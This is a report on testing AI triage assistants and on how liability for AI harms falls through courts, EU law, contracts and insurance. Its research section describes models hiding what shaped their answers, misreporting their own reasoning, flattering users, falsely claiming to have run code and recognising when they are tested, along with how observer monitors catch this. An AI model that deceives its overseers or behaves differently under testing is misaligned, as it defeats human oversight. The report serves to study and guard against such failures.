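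A hospital could use the same approach to test an assistant on its own patients' circumstances. It might write 50 messages as if from people who have no car, can't afford an ambulance or can't leave a confused parent at home. A nurse could then mark separately whether the assistant noticed the difficulty and whether the patient could follow its advice. If it noticed the difficulty but gave impractical advice, the vendor might be able to fix this by listing the local options in the standing instructions.

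### Explanations and internal activity

All of these tests are based on the model's answers. Another approach is to examine how it reached them. The easiest place to start is its written reasoning, although that can leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a claim that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Those models are from early 2025, but newer ones may not be easier to monitor. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites OpenAI research suggesting that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

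Researchers can sometimes check a model's explanation of its answer against its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of carrying the one.

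They also found evidence of competence that the model's answer alone wouldn't have revealed. They described a pregnant woman's symptoms and asked the model which other symptom to look for. Activity associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder, appeared inside the model although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model suggested a different symptom. So the model seems to have used a likely diagnosis to choose its question, as a doctor would. But this kind of analysis is laborious, and it gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

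A newer method trains the model to report on itself. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant that talks to users, but has its own channel and answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The training works roughly as follows:

1. The observer sees a user's message and predicts something about the assistant's reply. The researchers sample several real replies to get the correct answer.
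2. It sees a reply that the assistant wrote under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and learns to describe the behaviour without seeing the instruction.
3. In a further stage, it reasons about how the assistant would behave if someone edited the user's message. It earns a higher reward the closer its prediction is to what the assistant really does.

The researchers then tested whether the monitor could recognise kinds of misbehaviour it hadn't trained on, such as flattering the user or falsely claiming to have run code. They measured the chance that the monitor would give a higher suspicion score to a bad example than to a good one, where guessing would give 0.5.

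| Way of detecting misbehaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained observer, answering without reasoning | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Another model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Decoder that translates internal activity into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

Larger models that were trained on the same data but didn't share the assistant's parameters scored only 0.684 and 0.647, so access to its internals seems to help. The third stage of training made the observer better at reasoning about the assistant, but the observer still did worse with reasoning than without.

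A hospital might one day ask such an observer whether the assistant would have given the same advice if the patient hadn't said "crushing". The hospital could check some of the observer's answers by editing the message and running the assistant again. But the experiment involved one fairly small model, and the test for cheating on coding tasks had only 40 examples. None of the tests concerned triage, so an observer that is good at spotting flattery may still miss that the assistant has misunderstood heart attacks.

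Some models can detect when they are being tested, so a good result on any of these tests is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use than it appears, especially when the behaviour the tester wanted was easy to guess.

### What 92%, 78% and 60% could mean

The hospital should first check whether the drop from 92% to 78% is larger than chance would produce. If each exam had 200 questions and the hospital treats the two exams as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 7 to 21 points. With 50 questions in each, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 28 points.

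If the drop is real, it suggests that the assistant had seen the exam or relied on its wording. The rewording may also have made the questions harder, which the hospital can test by giving both versions to its nurses. Suppose the nurses score 90% on the original and 84% on the reworded exam. If the new wording affects people and software about equally, it explains six points of the assistant's 14-point drop, and the other eight are specific to the assistant. The hospital can then help separate memory from dependence on wording by giving the assistant questions it can't have seen, of similar difficulty and in the exam's usual style. If it scores 90% on those, memory isn't the problem.

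The vendor might also have run the exam ten times and published the best result. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports that in 42% of cases, GPT-5's advice on where to seek care was right on some runs and wrong on others, though the researchers entered the same text each time. Such variation makes the best of several runs look better than a typical one, even though it doesn't by itself lower the average. The hospital should ask for the average, or repeat the original exam itself.

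The fall from 78% to 60% suggests that the assistant struggles with what patients leave out or describe badly. A nurse could check this by interviewing the same patients and giving her notes to the assistant. If it now gets 73% right, missing information explains 13 of the 18 points, and the vendor should make the assistant ask more questions. If it gets only 61%, more questions probably won't help much, and the hospital should look for other causes. The patients may have had harder or more unusual problems than the people in the exam. The exam also offered answer choices, and the hospital may have been wrong about some of the patients' correct answers, for example because a patient recovered without a diagnosis.

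If the 60% is the share of patients who did the right thing, the assistant may have given good advice that some of them misunderstood or ignored. Clearer wording might then improve the result more than a better model would.

The hospital can't decide whether to use the assistant from an accuracy figure of 60% alone, even if the figure is reliable. Among 100 patients, the 40 mistakes might be 39 unnecessary visits and one missed emergency, or 25 unnecessary visits and 15 missed emergencies. An assistant that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but HealthCapital quotes a researcher's complaint that a tool offers no real guidance if it almost always recommends the same thing. The hospital therefore needs to count the two kinds of mistakes separately and compare them with what happens when similar patients use its telephone line or decide for themselves.

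### Who can run each test

Money isn't the main obstacle to most of this testing. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to put all 3,076 multiple-choice questions to twelve models, and about $19 more to ask most of them again without the choices. The nurses' time to write questions and check answers would cost the hospital far more. The hospital can do several of the most informative tests itself, because it has recent cases that no model has seen and patients who will use the assistant. To examine the model's training data and internal activity, it usually has to rely on the developer or on someone the developer has given access.

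| Test | Model developer | Vendor | Deployer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for exam questions | Yes | Only if the data is public | Only if the data is public | If the data is public, or by agreement |
| Reword questions or remove the answer choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the model or product |
| Write fresh questions | Yes, with clinicians' help | Yes, with clinicians' help | Yes, from its own recent cases | Yes, from newly published cases |
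| Remove or replace possible shortcuts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with access to the model or product |
| Audit an exam's questions and answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it can see the questions | Yes, if the exam is public |
| Run a trial with patients | With a hospital's help | With a hospital's help | Yes | With volunteers or a hospital's help |
| Check whether patients can follow the advice | Only in general terms | With local information | Yes | Yes, with people who know the area |
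| Compare written reasoning with behaviour | Yes | If the developer shares the reasoning | If the vendor passes it on | If the developer shares the reasoning |
| Examine internal activity or train an observer | Yes | Only for open-weight models | Only for open-weight models, with specialist help | For open-weight models, or by agreement |

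## Where responsibility has fallen after harm: courts, contracts and insurance

A hospital that could have run one of these tests but didn't may have to explain why in court. Courts have decided few cases in which an AI system in ordinary use harmed someone, and most of those decisions came early in the proceedings. A ruling that lets a case continue doesn't establish that anyone did anything wrong, and a settlement usually reveals little about who was to blame.

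| Case | Party sued | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Order to pay, 2024 |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Vendor | Rulings that let the case continue |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Manufacturer | Jury verdict, 2025, under appeal |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Developer and Google | Settlement, 2026 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Model developer | Claim and defence, 2025 |

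### The airline that answered for its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied in time, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

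In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, treated a customer's dispute over misleading information from the airline's chatbot as a case of negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and it saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

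Here responsibility fell on Air Canada, which could easily have prevented the harm by comparing the chatbot's answers with its own policy. But the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and no outside vendor took part, so the case doesn't show how an airline and its vendor should share a loss. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the tribunal's decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. The tribunal also left open whether a contract could have protected the airline, which relied on terms it never produced.

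The requirement of reasonable reliance limits such claims. If a chatbot offered a flight to Tokyo for a dollar, the passenger should suspect a mistake. Reed and colleagues mention a United Nations model law that makes a similar exception for automated contracts. Under that law, a company answers for what its system agrees to unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. This limit would help a hospital much less than an airline, because a patient with chest pain usually can't tell when a chatbot's advice is wrong.

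### The software vendor as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment software. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, so he had to argue that laws regulating employers also cover a software company.

Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, rejected the plaintiff's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But the discrimination laws also count an employer's "agent" as an employer. In July 2024 Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent, since its customers had delegated to it the work of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.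 Chang, in *Algorithm as Agent*, quotes her description of the software as "participating in the decisionmaking process". Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

An agent normally acts under someone else's control, but employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang argues that the law requires only a right of control, even if the employer never uses it. An employer can switch off a feature, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. On this reading, a vendor that scores applicants can be an agent, while one that only supplies a database of applications is not.

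Workday denies that it makes hiring decisions. *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, in The Spokesman-Review, quotes the company as saying, "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes." In January 2026 Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, a view that two federal appeals courts have taken, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin disagreed with Workday, and in March the company asked for permission to appeal early. In June she let most of the new claims under California law continue. According to FMG Law, she also allowed the argument that the software may penalise disabled people indirectly, for instance through gaps in their employment.

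The parties are now fighting over whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs say Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so one trial could settle whether it disadvantages older applicants, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday responded on 10 November, according to *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The company argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used the tools against all of them in the same way. It says most customers never used one of the three features in dispute, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the judge is due to hear arguments in March.

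That hearing could matter as much as the ruling on agents, because an applicant who sues alone may never find evidence of a bias that shows up only across many decisions. Workday can compare results across its customers, so it is well placed to find and fix a bias in its own software. But if employers' settings caused the differences, suing only Workday would leave out the people who chose those settings. Colorado's new act would require a court to divide the fault in such a case. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

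### The driver and the carmaker

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

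McGee had settled with both families' lawyers, so only Tesla faced the jury. The plaintiffs said the car should have had three features: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also objected to Tesla's warnings. In a pretrial order, the court had cited a 2016 Tesla video with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was only there for legal reasons. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* adds that Tesla had staged the footage.

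Tesla blamed McGee alone. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports the company on appeal, arguing that McGee overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product. More automatic braking might also have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there, risking a collision from behind.

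In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and aren't reduced to match its share of the fault. Tesla therefore has to pay about $242.6 million in total, nearly twice the compensation for the whole loss.

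How the loss is divided between Tesla and the driver could still affect the punitive damages. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against the company, or about $128 million. If the court also counted the driver's share of the loss, the limit would be $387 million, and the punitive award would fall within it.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the $243 million fatal crash verdict against Tesla in February 2026. Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025), appealed. On 9 November it was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

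The Chamber calls liability of this kind an "innovation tax" that will discourage companies from offering new safety features. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that lawyers who represent injured people reply that it encourages safer products. Both effects are plausible, since a company might drop a driver-assistance feature or restrict it to the roads it was designed for. Florida legislators considered a bill to limit such companies' liability, but it died in committee in March, according to Electrek.

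The easiest way to prevent the crash was for McGee to watch the road. But Tesla could have protected people from every similarly distracted driver, and the jury evidently thought the company should have done more.

### When the developer blames the user

Model developers have faced lawsuits over consumer chatbots, including several from the families of teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its founders and Google.

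In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims continue. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also accepted that the app could be a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Google remained a defendant partly because Garcia alleged that it had contributed to the underlying model, so a company might be liable for a component of someone else's chatbot. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or who had caused the death.

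The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. They also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued, which would mean the company had a warning that his parents did not have.

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and attributed the harm partly to misuse. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. They also warned users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of information.

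This defence seems weak where the developer could foresee that users would break the rule. Someone in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to consult the terms of use, and a developer that builds safeguards for people in crisis clearly expects some of them to use its system. The defence is stronger if a user hides what they are doing so well that the developer couldn't reasonably have noticed. It is stronger still against a business, such as a vendor that builds a triage assistant on a model whose developer forbids medical use, because the business has time to read the contract and lawyers to explain it.

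Terms of use also offer little protection against claims by people who never accepted them. Benavides Leon, for example, hadn't bought a Tesla. If a father asks the hospital's assistant about his daughter's symptoms, the daughter hasn't agreed to any terms.

### The EU's new product liability law

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability rules for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain damage to property and data. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

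Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state misses that deadline, a patient there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed a tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, where the writer had meant minutes. A vendor might likewise object that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The hospital's assistant is different because the software itself selects and produces the advice, and giving advice is its purpose. This distinction seems convincing, but the Court hasn't yet had to apply it to a chatbot.

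A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong answer may not prove a defect, since even a very good assistant is sometimes wrong. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court allowed a device to count as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure. A patient might similarly show that an update had made the assistant much more dangerous for people with chest pain.

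Several of the directive's rules suit software that changes after sale:

- A manufacturer that still controls its product can be liable for a defect that arrives with an update, or because it failed to supply an update needed for safety.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies or uses it commercially, can become liable as its manufacturer.
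- If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely.

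The company can challenge these presumptions. It can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict this defence.

Companies responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they can't exclude their liability by contract. A court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault, but not merely because somebody else, such as the hospital, helped cause the harm.

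A hospital that only deploys the assistant normally isn't liable under the directive, unless it supplied the product and can't name the vendor. If it puts its own brand on the assistant, as Hartford did with PatientGPT, it may count as the manufacturer. Otherwise the patient has to sue the hospital under national rules on negligence or medical care.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those negligence claims easier to prove, including claims against deployers. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. An injured patient may therefore have an easier case against the vendor than against the hospital, even if the hospital made the worse mistake.

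English courts will also have to decide how far existing law covers these cases. A group of legal experts consulted on a draft statement about this in January 2026. Reed and colleagues point out that people aren't liable for every failure of a machine or agent they use, because liability depends on what they could foresee and which precautions they took.

### How contracts move the cost

Courts decide what the injured person can recover, but contracts often decide which company ends up paying. They do this in four main ways.

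A usage policy limits what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's policy of September 2025, for example, required a qualified professional to review the output when a business used its models to give consumers healthcare advice. If a hospital skipped that review, the developer could argue that the hospital had broken the policy. The requirement may also prevent harm if the reviewer has enough time.

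A warranty is a promise about the product. Model developers typically promise little about accuracy and supply their services "as is". A vendor that wants a stronger warranty, such as a promise of 30 days' notice before the developer replaces a model, has to negotiate for it.

A liability cap sets the most one party can recover from the other. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. Business contracts often set the cap at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a vendor that pays €90,000 a year for a model could recover at most €90,000, even if a faulty update caused millions of euros of harm.

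An indemnity can move the cost of particular claims to another company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their models' output. These standard promises don't cover injuries to patients, so a hospital could be better protected against a publisher's copyright claim than against a family's claim over a patient's death.

These terms can be reasonable, because a developer that charges a few cents for a request can't sensibly insure every decision somebody makes with the answer. But a low liability cap gives the developer less reason to test an update, and small vendors can rarely negotiate a higher one. Colorado has made some indemnities void in discrimination cases for this reason.

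### What insurers will cover

A company can pass some of its remaining risk to an insurer, but insurers have become more cautious about AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other claims that arise from generative AI.

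The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for some of its professional and management policies. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also sought regulators' permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

One reason for this caution is that the same model can fail in many places at once. An insurer can fairly easily cover one hospital's mistake with premiums from the others. If a faulty update harms patients at 200 hospitals in the same week, the other hospitals have claims too, and their premiums can't cover them all.

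Other insurers see a new market. In 2025 the company Armilla began to offer cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. To decide what performance to expect, such an insurer will probably want the hospital's test results, and it may charge less if someone monitors the system. The lower price could give the hospital a financial reason to monitor well, but only if the insurer can tell whether the monitoring is good or just well documented.

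Insurance doesn't cover everything a court may order. Florida generally doesn't let a company insure itself against punitive damages for its own wrongdoing, so Tesla would have to pay most of the award itself if the award survives the appeal. Insurers have an interest in the outcome of the appeal, and one of their main trade associations joined the Chamber's brief.

### One injury, from claim to payment

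In the chest-pain case, the vendor launched its assistant in the EU in January 2028. The developer released a faulty update, the vendor's staff dismissed an alert, the hospital didn't test the new version, and a patient died. Suppose the family's loss is €600,000 and the assistant carries the vendor's brand.

The family's easiest claim is probably against the vendor. The directive covers the assistant because the vendor put it on the market after December 2026. The vendor can't avoid liability by arguing that the software was safe at launch if it had authorised the developer to update the model. The family can ask the court for the alert and the update records. If these show that the assistant no longer met a mandatory safety requirement on accuracy, the court will presume that it was defective.

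The family must also connect the defect to the death. Suppose the update raised the rate of wrong advice for chest pain from 2% to 20%. Of every 20 patients who got wrong advice after the update, about two would have got it anyway, so the chance that the update caused this patient's wrong advice is 18/20, or 90%. If prompt treatment would have saved three in four such patients, the chance that the update caused his death is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%. That would be enough where the standard is "more likely than not", though some European courts require more certainty. If the rate had risen only from 2% to 3%, the chance that the update caused his death would be 25%, and the family would probably need other evidence or one of the presumptions.

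The family could also sue the developer, as the maker of a defective component. The developer would reply that a general-purpose model isn't defective just because it is bad at triage, especially if the developer's terms prohibited that use. That defense would be weaker if the developer knew about the vendor's product and had agreed to supply the model for it. The hospital could be liable for negligence because it skipped the test. The nurse who approved the draft would probably not have to pay damages herself, since employers are usually liable for their staff's mistakes.

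Suppose all three companies are liable, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the vendor and 20% to the hospital. The table shows who bears the loss if the family collects the full sum from one company, which then recovers what it can from the others.

| Situation | Developer | Vendor | Hospital | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family sues the vendor, no liability cap | €300,000 | €180,000 | €120,000 | €600,000 |
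| Family sues the vendor, developer's liability to it capped at €90,000 | €90,000 | €390,000 | €120,000 | €600,000 |
| Vendor is bankrupt and uninsured, family sues the developer | €480,000 | 0 | €120,000 | €600,000 |

In the second row, the contract shifts €210,000 of liability from the developer, which released the faulty update, to the vendor, which had less power to prevent it. The family is unaffected as long as the vendor can pay. If the vendor's insurance excludes AI, a few such claims could bankrupt the vendor.

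The third row depends on the family proving that the model itself was defective. If the family can't prove this and the vendor has no money, it has to rely on its negligence claim against the hospital. National law would then determine whether the hospital owes the full €600,000 or only its own €120,000.
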